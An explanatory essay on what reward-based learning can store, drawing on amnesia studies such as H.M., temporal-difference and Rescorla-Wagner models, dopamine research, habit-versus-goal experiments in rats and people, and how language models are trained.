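# What reward-driven learning can and cannot store: skills, habits and facts in brains and machines

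## Kinds of memory and kinds of teaching signal

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. The reward is a number, or its biological counterpart in a brain, that measures how good the outcome was but doesn't specify what the right action would have been. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting learns this way, and so does a chess program whose only feedback is a win, a draw or a loss. Neuroscientists use reinforcement learning theory to explain how animals form habits, and AI companies use it to train language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots.

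Hardly anyone doubts that reward can build skills and habits. It is less clear whether reward can teach facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France or what happened last Tuesday. The answer depends a good deal on what "fact" and "teach" mean, so this section distinguishes between kinds of memory and between the signals a learner can learn from.

### Skills, facts and events

In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man with disabling epilepsy, known as H.M. The seizures became rarer, but H.M. forgot the events of the day nearly as fast as they happened. His intelligence was intact. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that in 1962 he had an IQ of 118 but scored 64 on a memory scale, which is grossly abnormal. Later, after six months of mounting cigarette lighters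 on cardboard frames in a workshop, he could not describe the job.

He could still learn a new skill, though. The psychologist Brenda Milner gave him a five-pointed star with a double outline and asked him to trace it with a pencil while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) reports that H.M. learned the skill over ten trials and kept it across three days. At the end he did not remember having done the task before.

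Findings like this one led psychologists to distinguish two kinds of memory. Declarative memory is conscious knowledge of facts and events, which a person can report and use flexibly. Procedural memory is expressed in performance. It builds up gradually, usually by repetition, and a person can say little about what it contains. It includes skills such as mirror drawing, and habits, which are responses that a situation triggers and that persist when the learner no longer wants the outcome. Declarative memory includes semantic memory, which holds general facts (Paris is the capital of France), and episodic memory, which holds particular events with their time and place (the afternoon on which a teacher said so). H.M.'s operation badly damaged his ability to form either. Amnesia also spares simple conditioning and some other kinds of learning that "procedural" doesn't describe well, and Squire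 calls all of them, including skills and habits, "nondeclarative".

Gilbert Ryle drew a philosophical version of this distinction before H.M.'s operation. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagined a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, recites them on demand, and still plays stupidly. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that various things are true. The opponent would also have to know how to apply the maxims, and if he were given further truths about how to apply them, he would have to know how to apply those too.

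Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received verbal instructions every time he sat down to trace the star. They therefore object to treating the two distinctions as one and saying that H.M. kept his knowing-how and lost his knowing-that. They cite a later experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools. The patients got better at handling the tools from day to day, but only when the experimenters explained the tools again each day. On Stanley and Krakauer's view, a real skill such as tennis requires knowledge of facts about what to do as well as "motor acuity", the growing precision of the movements themselves, and H.M. could retain only the acuity. They also deny that people must be able to put a fact into words to know it. A punch-drunk boxer, for example, may know how to fight a left-hander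 but be able to explain it only by raising his fists and saying "this is how".

The objection seems right about skill as a whole, but something in H.M. still improved with practice and lasted for days without any help from a memory of the practice. The larger dispute over whether knowing how is a special sort of factual knowledge continues. *Knowledge How*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes a non-swimmer whose instructor points at someone in the pool and says, truly, that this is a way to swim. The non-swimmer believes it but still cannot swim. Defenders of the factual view reply that he knows the right fact, but not in a practical form that he can act on. Critics find this notion of a practical form obscure. We can leave the dispute unsettled here as long as we sort memories by what the learner can do with them.

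### Rewards, answers and observations

Memory does not divide neatly into skills and habits learned from reward and facts learned from instruction. When H.M. learned mirror drawing, he could see the pencil leave the outline and on which side, so he knew the direction of his error, which a reward does not provide. Procedural memory therefore need not come from reward, and which kinds of memory reward can produce is a question for experiments.

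Feedback much closer to a bare reward figured in a card-sorting test that H.M. took in 1962. The subject has to sort cards by colour, form or number. The examiner never announces the rule, indicates only whether each placement is right, and changes the rule after ten right placements in a row. Milner and colleagues report that H.M. completed all six stages within 84 cards, and that he believed afterwards that he had sorted by one principle throughout. Right-or-wrong feedback had redirected him several times and left nothing he could report. (Each stage asks for very little memory, so this is no evidence about lasting storage.)

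A second signal is the given answer. A teacher supplies the correct response, and the learner can compare it with his own and see what to change. The third is the next observation, and it needs no teacher at all: the learner predicts what will come next, and the world provides the correction. An animal that hears a tone shortly before each puff of air to its eye comes to blink at the tone. Squire (2009), in *Memory and Brain Systems*, locates the essential memory for this in the cerebellum, well outside the declarative system, so learning from observations is no guarantee of a fact either. (Temporal-difference learning, an influential theory of learning from reward, also works by prediction, but the learner predicts future reward.)

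Language models learn from all three signals, usually in sequence. Pretraining comes first and uses the next observation. The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. The quantity to reduce, called the loss, is at each position

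loss = −ln p(actual next token | text so far).

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability p of 0.01, the loss there is about 4.6; at 0.6 it is about 0.5. The correction raises the model's score for "Paris" in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. The signal therefore contains the missing part of the fact. The same fact also appears in many other sentences, with different wording and with the names in the other order, which presumably helps the model use it in more than one way.

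In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with good responses, written by people or by another model, and trains the pretrained model to reproduce the responses token by token. The training computation is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss usually counts only the response tokens. There is far less data than in pretraining, and the developer has chosen it to show the model how to respond, for instance by answering a question instead of adding five more of the same type. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach new facts, since the responses state them, but a model that has learned to reproduce a sentence may be unable to do much else with it.

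Training on reward usually comes last. The language model writes its own answer and receives a score, either from a model of human preferences (RLHF) or from an automatic check of the answer (RLVR). If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Lyon", a score of zero doesn't identify "Paris" as the correct answer.

### Testing whether a stored item is a fact

A correct response does not show which kind of memory produced it. When Scoville performed on monkeys the operation he had performed on H.M., they still seemed able to learn tasks that H.M. could not. The reason took years to emerge. Squire explains that the monkeys were learning to tell objects apart as a habit, over hundreds of trials, whereas a person would simply remember which object was the right one. The monkeys' memory loss became visible only in tasks that showed them an object once and then tested their memory of it.

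So the first behavioural test of a fact is whether it can be learned from one exposure. *Knowledge How* quotes Ryle on the contrast: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." This is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions on both sides. A child knocked over once by a large dog may fear dogs for life, and Squire counts that fear as nondeclarative. H.M., meanwhile, learned a few facts after his operation, presumably through much repetition. When Milner and colleagues showed him a Kennedy half-dollar in 1968, he recognised the president and knew of his assassination in 1963.

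Another test is to change the context. Squire describes severely amnesic patients who, given enough time, learned a task by trial and error. At the start of each session they could not say what the task was, yet they performed it. Their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the task's format. A person who knew the underlying facts would have carried them over to the new format.

Another way to tell a fact from a habit is to test recall in the reverse direction. A habit links a cue to a response, so a learner who has only the habit can produce "Paris" when given "France" but not the reverse. Someone who has learned that Paris is the capital of France can recall either name from the other. Failing this test doesn't prove that a learner has only a habit, because people who clearly know something can also struggle to recall it in an order they haven't practised.

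The most demanding test is whether the learner can use the item as a premise, combining it with something else to reach a conclusion that nobody has taught. H.M. could do this a little. When asked who succeeded Kennedy, he did not remember but said that it "must have been the vice-president, because that's the law". He was applying a general rule to a fact from after his operation. A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a success, because the learner may have the facts but lack the skill of reasoning with them. Ryle borrows an example from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument, and even accepts that they entail the conclusion, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows.

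A trainer could teach a parrot to say "Paris" after the question "What is the capital of France?" by giving it a nut each time it does. After some weeks of this the parrot is right every time, but it is doubtful that it knows the capital of France. It needed weeks of rewards to learn one answer, and it cannot say where the French government sits or which country has Paris as its capital. If it hears that Anna lives in the capital of France, it cannot say which city she lives in. If the trainer asks for the capital of Spain, it may well say "Paris", since the two questions sound so alike. The parrot has learned something close to the "verbal habits" that Ryle's imagined opponent attributes to the stupid chess player, and to a schoolboy who has learned his multiplication table by rote.

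A trainer could also reward the bird for the right response to each of those questions, and it might eventually answer them all, but it would only have learned more habits. The tests are evidence of more than habit only when they use questions that were left out of the training.

A child who has heard of Lyon, Marseille and Paris, but is unsure which is the capital of France, might guess "Paris" and get a nod from the teacher. The nod is no richer a signal than the parrot's nut, but the child may pass all four tests the same afternoon, because she understood the question, had a short list of candidates, and took the nod as evidence about France. The parrot's failure is therefore evidence about parrots and habits, and much less about reward in general. A pretrained language model's results are harder to interpret than the parrot's or the child's. If the model passes every test after reward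 training, it may have held the fact since pretraining, and the only way to find out is to compare it with the same model before reward training.

### Four roles of reward

"Reward cannot teach facts" could thus mean several things, and it is a different claim for each role that reward might play.

The claim that no fact gets into a learner through reward alone is most plausible if it means that reward cannot supply the content of a memory. The parrot got the sound "Paris" from its trainer's voice, and the child already knew the name. But the child learned from the nod which city was the capital of France, and anyone who says that reward can never supply content has to explain why that should not count.

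Reward might instead affect only how long the learner remembers a fact, while the fact itself is learned through the senses. If reward does not teach facts in this sense, rewarded and unrewarded facts should fade at the same rate. Memory does have controls of this general kind. Squire describes an experiment in which volunteers rated how arousing they found a set of neutral and distressing scenes, then took a memory test two weeks later. Greater amygdala activity during viewing was associated with higher arousal ratings and better memory. Arousal is not reward, so the experiment shows only that some signal can influence what is kept, not that reward does.

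Or the learner may already know the fact but have trouble recalling it, like a name on the tip of the tongue. Rewarding correct answers could then make recall more reliable without adding any fact. On an ordinary quiz, this improvement looks the same as new knowledge because the score goes up either way. The claim that reward cannot even improve recall is a strong one, and it could be false even if reward cannot add new facts.

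Finally, reward can train a learner to use a store outside its own memory, such as a notebook, a set of files or a search engine. An agent rewarded for correct answers may learn what to write down and when to look it up. The reward has then taught it a skill, or knowing how in Ryle's sense, while facts such as the capital of France are stored in the notebook. Without the notebook, the agent can no longer answer, though it still has the skill.

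## Reward prediction errors and the values they store

A rat that sees a light before every meal soon goes to the feeder when the light comes on. This learning depends on more than how often light and food occur together, as an effect called blocking shows. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a rat that has already learned that the light predicts food. The experimenter adds a sound, so that light and sound come on together and food still follows. The rat still expects food when it sees the light, but it behaves as though the sound predicted nothing. The sound gave the rat no new information because it already expected the food.

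Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule in 1972. After each trial, the strength V(X) of a cue X changes by

ΔV(X) = αβ(λ − V_total).

Here α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that represent how noticeable the cue is and how fast the reward drives learning, λ is the maximum strength the reward can support, and V_total is the summed strength of all the cues present. The bracket is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. If αβ is 0.5 and λ is 1, the light's strength rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the first three trials and eventually approaches 1. When the sound is then added, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the sound's strength stays at zero however many more meals follow. If the light and sound had appeared together from the start, each would have gained 0.5 on the first trial, and learning would have stopped there.

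A diary of the rat's meals would show the sound next to the food dozens of times, but the cue strengths contain no trace of it. Schultz and colleagues remark that their own model, which also learns from errors, "stores predictions rather than correlations". (The rat may remember the sound in some other way. Blocking only concerns what it expects.)

### The temporal-difference error

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it can't represent when in the trial the animal expects the food. It also fails when one cue predicts another. Suppose an experimenter pairs a light with food, then pairs a new tone with the light and gives no food. Animals often come to respond to the tone. But on the tone trials λ is 0 and the light's strength is about 1, so the rule can only lower the tone's strength below zero.

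Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto dealt with both problems in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning. What the learner estimates is value, the total future reward it can expect from the present moment t:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …].

E means the average over everything that might happen, r(t) is the reward at time t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To check such an estimate directly, an animal would have to wait for all the rewards to arrive and remember which of its earlier predictions to correct. TD learning avoids the wait. If the estimates are right, the value now equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment, and any mismatch is an error that the learner can use at once:

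δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

V(present state) ← V(present state) + αδ.

A state is the situation as the learner represents it, δ is the TD error, and α is now the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time. The theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state.

Suppose each trial has two states, a cue A and then a delay B, with a reward of 1 on leaving B. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), both values start at zero, and the learner updates A before B. On trial 1, the error on moving from A to B is 0 because V(B) is still 0. On leaving B, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(B) rises to 0.5. On trial 2, the step from A to B produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the learner uses its prediction at B to raise V(A) to 0.25 before that trial's reward arrives.

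The cue's arrival also produces an error. If the learner can't tell when the next cue is due, and the wait between trials has zero value, this error equals V(A) at the start of the trial.

| Trial | Error when A appears | Error from A to B | Error at the reward | V(A) afterwards | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
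| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three errors add up to 1 on every trial. Learning moves this surprise backwards from the reward, through the delay, to the cue, which is the one event the learner still can't predict. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, the error on leaving B is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

### Training a policy with the same error

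An animal needs more than values to act. Schultz and colleagues describe a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn and discovers it only many steps later, at a dead end. The rat then has to work out which of its actions was the mistake, which is known as the temporal credit assignment problem.

The actor-critic scheme solves this with two sets of numbers. A critic learns the value of each place by the TD rule. An actor stores a preference for each action in each place, and the rat is more likely to take actions with higher preferences. These preferences make up the policy. After each action, the actor adds a fraction of the critic's error to the preference for that action. Suppose one arm of a junction leads to a place worth 1 and the other to a dead end worth 0, and the rat has been choosing at random, so the junction is worth 0.5. Turning towards the good arm gives an error of +0.5 and turning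 towards the dead end gives −0.5, and both errors occur before any food appears. As the rat learns to choose the good arm, the junction's value rises to 1, the error disappears and the preferences settle.

Useful behaviour can require very little storage. Schultz and colleagues simulated a creature with three colour-sensitive neurons and let it encounter blue, green and red blocks that held large, medium and small rewards. It learned only three numbers, one weight for each colour. It could then compare directions by looking from one place to another, because a view with more blue in it produced a positive error.

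### Dopamine neurons

According to the dopamine hypothesis, the brain broadcasts this kind of error using dopamine, a chemical messenger. The relevant dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain and send fibres to the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and to the frontal cortex. In the recordings that Schultz and colleagues review, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on and got a drop of juice for it. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired after the light instead. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, although nothing after the light signalled the time. These three results match the first row of the table, the last row and the case of the withheld reward.

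Later recordings showed a closer match. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the responses of monkey dopamine neurons quantitatively matched the TD error, calculated as the difference between the sum of several future rewards and its prediction. The match is weaker for negative errors. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) point out in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that dopamine neurons fire so little at rest that they have little room to fire less. When rewards are uncertain, positive and negative errors therefore don't cancel when averaged over trials, and the average shows a slow rise that other researchers had taken for a signal of uncertainty.

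In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the bursts cause learning, which recordings can't show. They used the blocking procedure in rats and activated dopamine neurons with light (optogenetics) when the fully expected reward arrived. This restored the error that blocking removes, and the rats learned about the added cue after all.

In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced natural reward with a pulse of light that stimulated dopamine fibres in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Mice smelled an odour, and the pulse followed on three quarters of its trials. Over training, the dopamine signal developed a response to the odour, a dip when the pulse failed to come, and a weaker response to a pulse that the odour had predicted. Neurons in the same area that carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor developed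 a raised response to the odour that looked like a stored value.

Campbell and colleagues then stimulated those D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell when it stopped, and it followed several more complicated patterns as a TD calculation would. So part of the subtraction seems to be built into the circuit. The learned effects were small, about 5 per cent of the response to an unexpected drop of water, and the group suggests that the stimulation may have lacked something that a natural reward provides. Still, the stimulation was enough to build up a value for the odour even though the mice tasted and swallowed nothing, as one would expect if the signal doesn't have to specify what the reward was.

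### Does the error move backwards?

In the table, the error moves back through the delay to the cue. For years nobody saw dopamine activity do this. The burst at the reward shrank and another grew at the cue, with no activity moving between them. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice* found that the two changes also happened at different speeds. The response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, while the response to the odour took weeks to develop. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* reports that in another experiment with mice, the response to the reward didn't decrease significantly. As its title suggests, that paper proposes a different role for dopamine, setting how fast an animal learns from its actions.

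Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, answered part of this. They trained mice new to such tasks, lengthened the delay between odour and water, and examined each animal separately because the mice learned at different speeds. In every mouse, the peak of dopamine activity during the delay moved towards the odour, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average, so a shift of one second would take some 250 trials. The timing of the animals' licking didn't move with it. Earlier studies had mostly used well-trained animals, which learn faster, and new cues, which can excite dopamine neurons from the first trial and so hide a small moving peak. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reports the shift in both the cells' activity and dopamine release.

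This is good evidence for TD learning, because a learner that waited for the outcome and then corrected all its predictions at once would not show such a shift. It doesn't explain why responses at the cue and at the reward change at such different speeds.

### Learning backwards from the reward

The main rival theory reverses the question that the learner asks. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals don't directly learn how often a cue is followed by a reward. When a reward arrives, they look back and learn how often such rewards had the cue before them. The name of the model is ANCCR, for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It obtains the forward prediction from the backward one by Bayes' rule:

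P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

The two probabilities can be very different. If every reward follows a tone, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the backward probability is 100 per cent and the forward one is 10 per cent. On this account, dopamine controls the backward learning that takes place when something important happens, rather than signalling an error in predicted value.

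Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart. They gave thirsty mice a short tone followed by a drop of sugar water, either about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, and the second needed 8.8. With ten times the spacing, the mice needed about a tenth of the trials, so the total time was about the same. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule. Mice that got only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as the first group, so having fewer rewards a day doesn't explain the difference. When Burke and colleagues left out half of the rewards at random, the mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. The proportion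 did not hold at one trial an hour, where the mice took 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

In ANCCR the backward association changes only when a reward arrives, so it makes sense for each reward to count for more when rewards are rare. In TD learning the rate α is a free parameter. Burke and colleagues found that a standard TD model couldn't reproduce the rule and that one with α adjusted to the spacing came much closer, but they object that nothing in TD theory requires the adjustment. This is a fair criticism of how the theory explains the speed of learning, though it does less to undermine the theory's account of what the animal ends up learning.

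Another of their results is harder to explain with TD learning. In the worked example, V(B) reaches 0.5 after one trial while V(A) is still 0, so a missing reward should begin to produce a dip in dopamine earlier in training than the cue begins to produce a burst. In mice that got the reward half the time, the burst at the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after about 107. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, which could hide small dips, but perhaps not for that long.

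There is also evidence against a purely backward measure. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that water followed odour A on 75 per cent of trials. One group then got extra water without warning, and both their licking at odour A and their dopamine response to it fell. Another group got the same extra water, but always after a different odour, C. Their licking at odour A did not change, and their dopamine response to it fell much less. The share of rewards that odour A preceded had dropped equally in both groups, so a purely backward measure does not explain the difference.

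A TD model can explain this result if waiting between trials has a value. Unannounced water raises that value, so the arrival of odour A produces a smaller increase. If the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.4 and odour A is worth 0.75, the error at the odour falls from 0.75 to 0.35. When odour C announces the extra water, waiting without an odour still has little value, so the error at odour A changes little. But TD theory doesn't specify how an animal divides the wait into states, and one version that Qian and colleagues tried, which assumed perfect timing, wrongly predicted a drop in both groups. This freedom raises the concern that a modeller could choose the states to fit the data. To address it in part, they trained neural networks on TD errors, and the networks developed states much like those of their best hand-built model.

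Jeong's group later tested forgetting. If a tone stops leading to sugar water, mice stop licking at it, but they start again within a few trials once the sugar water returns, so some memory must have survived. A plain table of values doesn't explain this, because the tone's value has gone back to zero. ANCCR implies that the surviving memory should fade only when rewards arrive without the tone. In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) trained mice on two tones and then stopped rewarding the first. Mice that kept getting rewards after the second tone later relearned the first as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40 per cent never relearned it. Relearning was also slow when those rewards came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to the first tone. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine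 neurons during the rewards, relearning was fast again.

Rival models that store separate values for separate inferred contexts can explain why an old memory survives, but they have trouble explaining how rewards erase it days later. If other laboratories replicate the finding, it will be the best evidence that reward-driven learning includes a backward-looking memory. For now, most of the evidence for ANCCR comes from one laboratory in San Francisco, and much of the recent defence of TD learning comes from one at Harvard. Both sides accept that dopamine at the time of a reward drives learning, but they disagree about what the brain computes from it.

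### What a value leaves out

Suppose one rat presses a lever for food and another presses a lever for water, and the second wants water exactly as much as the first wants food, so the reward is 1 for both. If they start with the same values and press equally often, every TD error is the same for both rats, and so is every value and every preference in the actor. Nobody could tell from the finished tables which rat had received food and which had received water.

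Dopamine neurons also don't signal what the reward was. In the monkey recordings, their bursts didn't differ between a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, and Schultz and colleagues warn that a learner with only this signal might "approach food when it is actually thirsty". They infer that other parts of the brain must identify the reward. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, dopamine responses to a cue also don't distinguish a likely small reward from an unlikely large one if the expected value is the same.

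The lever's entry would still be 1 in both worlds even if the value tables had added states for "food in the mouth" and "water in the mouth", so it would not record whether pressing leads to food or water. The two tables would differ, because one would have an entry for food and the other an entry for water. But the rat would tell those states apart by taste, and the reward would only assign each a value.

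That missing link is knowledge of how the world works, and there are signs that animals have it. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) tracked dopamine in rats foraging in a changing maze. Some of the values reflected in the dopamine signal spread step by step along the paths a rat had taken, as in TD learning. Others changed throughout the maze by inference from an internal model, which requires the rat to know how the places connect. ANCCR also stores more than a number, because it records which cue came before which reward. When Burke and colleagues gave mice extra chocolate milk between widely spaced drops of sugar water, the mice needed 12 trials to learn about the tone. If they had counted all rewards together, they would have been expected to need about 27, so they mostly tracked the two drinks separately.

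A table of values can't make that separation, which matters when the rat's needs change. If the first rat has just eaten its fill, its lever still has a value of 1, and the rat has to press it and get the food to learn that the food is no longer worth having.

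## Habits, goals and knowledge of the world

A rat that has eaten its fill may not need trial and error to learn to stop pressing a lever for food. If it knows that the lever brings food, and it doesn't want food, it can stop at once. Psychologists call an action goal-directed when the animal does it because it expects a particular outcome and wants that outcome now. A habit is triggered by the situation, whether or not the animal wants the outcome. Skill is how well the animal carries out an action, whatever prompted it.

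Driving home takes skill, habit and knowledge, and each can fail while the others still work. A woman who hires a car with unfamiliar pedals brakes clumsily, but she still turns at the usual corners without thinking and knows where she is going. When a closed road forces her onto strange streets, her habits don't help, but she still drives smoothly and can plan a way round. In the week after she moves house, she may drive smoothly and by habit to her old address, failing to use her knowledge that she has moved.

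### Spoiling the reward

A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks the same as one that presses it to get food. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell them apart, now called outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, with no lever present, they let the rats eat the pellets and made them ill afterwards. The usual method is an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Control rats get the same pellets and injection, but hours apart, so they don't connect the two. The experimenter offers free pellets to check that the other rats no longer want them. Then the experimenter returns the lever and counts the presses, without delivering any pellets.

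The test has to be run without pellets. If a press brought a pellet, the rat would taste it, dislike it and press less from then on, so the experimenter could not tell what the rat had known beforehand.

Suppose training has given the lever a cached value of 1, a number the rat stores and looks up instead of recalculating. The illness came when there was no lever to press, so no TD error has changed that value. When the lever returns, it is still worth 1 to both the rats that were ill after eating and the control rats. Both groups then find that pressing brings nothing, and the value falls equally fast in both. A learner with only cached values should therefore press as much after the illness as a control rat.

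A rat that knows what the lever does can instead calculate

value of pressing = P(pellet | press) × present value of a pellet.

If one press in ten brings a pellet, the expected value of a press is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 before the illness and 0.1 × 0 = 0 afterwards, so the rat should hold back from the start.

Rats with moderate training press less after devaluation, so they must have stored something about the outcome. After much longer training, they often keep pressing. Whether rats form habits also depends on the reward schedule. They tend to remain goal-directed when every press has the same chance of producing food, so that faster pressing brings more of it. Habits form more easily when food becomes available only after unpredictable waits and extra presses gain little.

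Persistence in this test, though, indicates only that the rat did not use what it knew about the outcome, not what it used instead. The result can also depend on how strongly the outcome is devalued. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with a particular reward makes a subject more inclined to take the action that earns it. Weak devaluation, such as letting the subject eat its fill, left this tendency intact, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. Some responses that seem to be habits may therefore depend on their outcomes when the outcome becomes bad enough.

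### A maze learned without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats need a reward to learn a maze. They gave hungry rats one trial a day. Some rats found food in the goal box every day, some never did, and some found it only from day 11 onwards.

Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows the rats' errors over 17 days. The rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never got food improved only a little. The late-fed rats did no better than the unfed ones at first, but their errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. From then on they performed as well as the rats that had always got food, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

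A plain TD learner could not have done this, because it carries value back towards the start only about one step per run. A version that keeps a trace of recent steps could credit the whole day-11 run at once, but it would credit its wrong turns along with the right ones. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until food appeared. This is called latent learning. On this reading, the rats learned only one thing from the meal on day 11, that there was food in the goal box, and they learned it from one exposure.

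The late-fed rats may still have learned the right turns from a mild reward, perhaps the chance to leave the maze, since even the unfed rats improved somewhat. Food could then have motivated the late-fed rats to use what they had learned. The error curves alone don't rule this out, but later experiments with people come closer to doing so.

### Learning a model of the world

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan put the contrast between habits and goals into the language of reinforcement learning. Model-free control looks up cached values. Model-based control uses a model of the world, an estimate of which state each action leads to, and searches ahead through it as a chess player plans moves. If T(s, a, s′) is the estimated probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, then

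value of a in s = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [reward in s′ + value of the best action in s′],

where the sum runs over every state that might come next. If a reward changes, so does the result of the next search. Cached values take no effort to use but go out of date. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain weighs the two methods by how certain each is. This could explain why long training produces habits, since a cached value becomes more reliable with every trial that confirms it.

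The model itself can be learned without any reward. Each time the learner sees which state follows, it can compute a state prediction error and correct its estimate:

SPE = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

T(s, a, s′) ← T(s, a, s′) + η × SPE.

Here s′ is the state that followed and η is a learning rate. The probabilities of the other states shrink in proportion, so the total remains 1. Suppose a button can lead to a green or a blue picture, the learner starts at 0.5 for each, and η is 0.2. After one green picture, the estimate for green is 0.6, and after a second it is 0.68. If blue then appears, the error is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, and the estimate for blue rises to 0.456. A language model gets a similar correction in pretraining.

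Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, looked for this error in people. Eighteen volunteers lay in a brain scanner and moved through a tree of abstract pictures. From the first picture, a left or right button press led to one of two others, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a second press led to one of three final pictures. For 80 trials the volunteers pressed the button indicated on the screen and earned nothing. The experimenters then told them that the final pictures were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and let them choose freely for another 80 trials.

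A model-free learner would have had to guess on the first free trial, because all its values would still have been zero. Thirteen of the 18 volunteers made the better choice, which is only just better than chance on a one-sided test. Gläscher and colleagues found stronger evidence by fitting a learning model to the free choices, using the order in which each person had seen the unrewarded trials. When they shuffled those trials 1,000 times, 99.6 per cent of the shuffled versions fitted the choices worse, so the unrewarded trials had influenced what people chose later. Mild rewards for correct turns can't explain this, because the screen had shown them which button to press each time. The volunteers also passed the most demanding test of a fact, because they combined where the buttons led with what the pictures were worth.

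In the scans, state prediction errors correlated with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex and a parietal region, and reward prediction errors with activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* also links reward errors to the ventral striatum and state errors to the prefrontal cortex, but with the insula in place of the parietal region.

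A mixture of the two methods explained the volunteers' choices best. The fitted weight on their model started at 0.63 and halved about every eight trials, so cached values took over surprisingly fast for a task that people had only just learned.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues used a similar task to separate the two kinds of control trial by trial. A person first chooses between A and B. A usually leads to a green pair of options and B to a blue pair, but each occasionally leads to the other pair. The person then picks one option from that pair and sometimes gets a reward.

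Suppose someone chooses A, reaches the blue pair by the rare route, and wins. Model-free control favours A, because choosing A was followed by a reward. Model-based control favours B, because the reward came from the blue pair and B is more likely to lead there.

| After choosing A | Model-free control favours | Model-based control favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, reward | A | A |
| Usual route, no reward | B | B |
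| Rare route, reward | A | B |
| Rare route, no reward | B | A |

People's choices showed both model-free and model-based influences. The error signal in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched the mixture in people's choices. Daw and colleagues had expected that signal to be purely model-free. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model-free system in the striatum works separately from a planner in the cortex.

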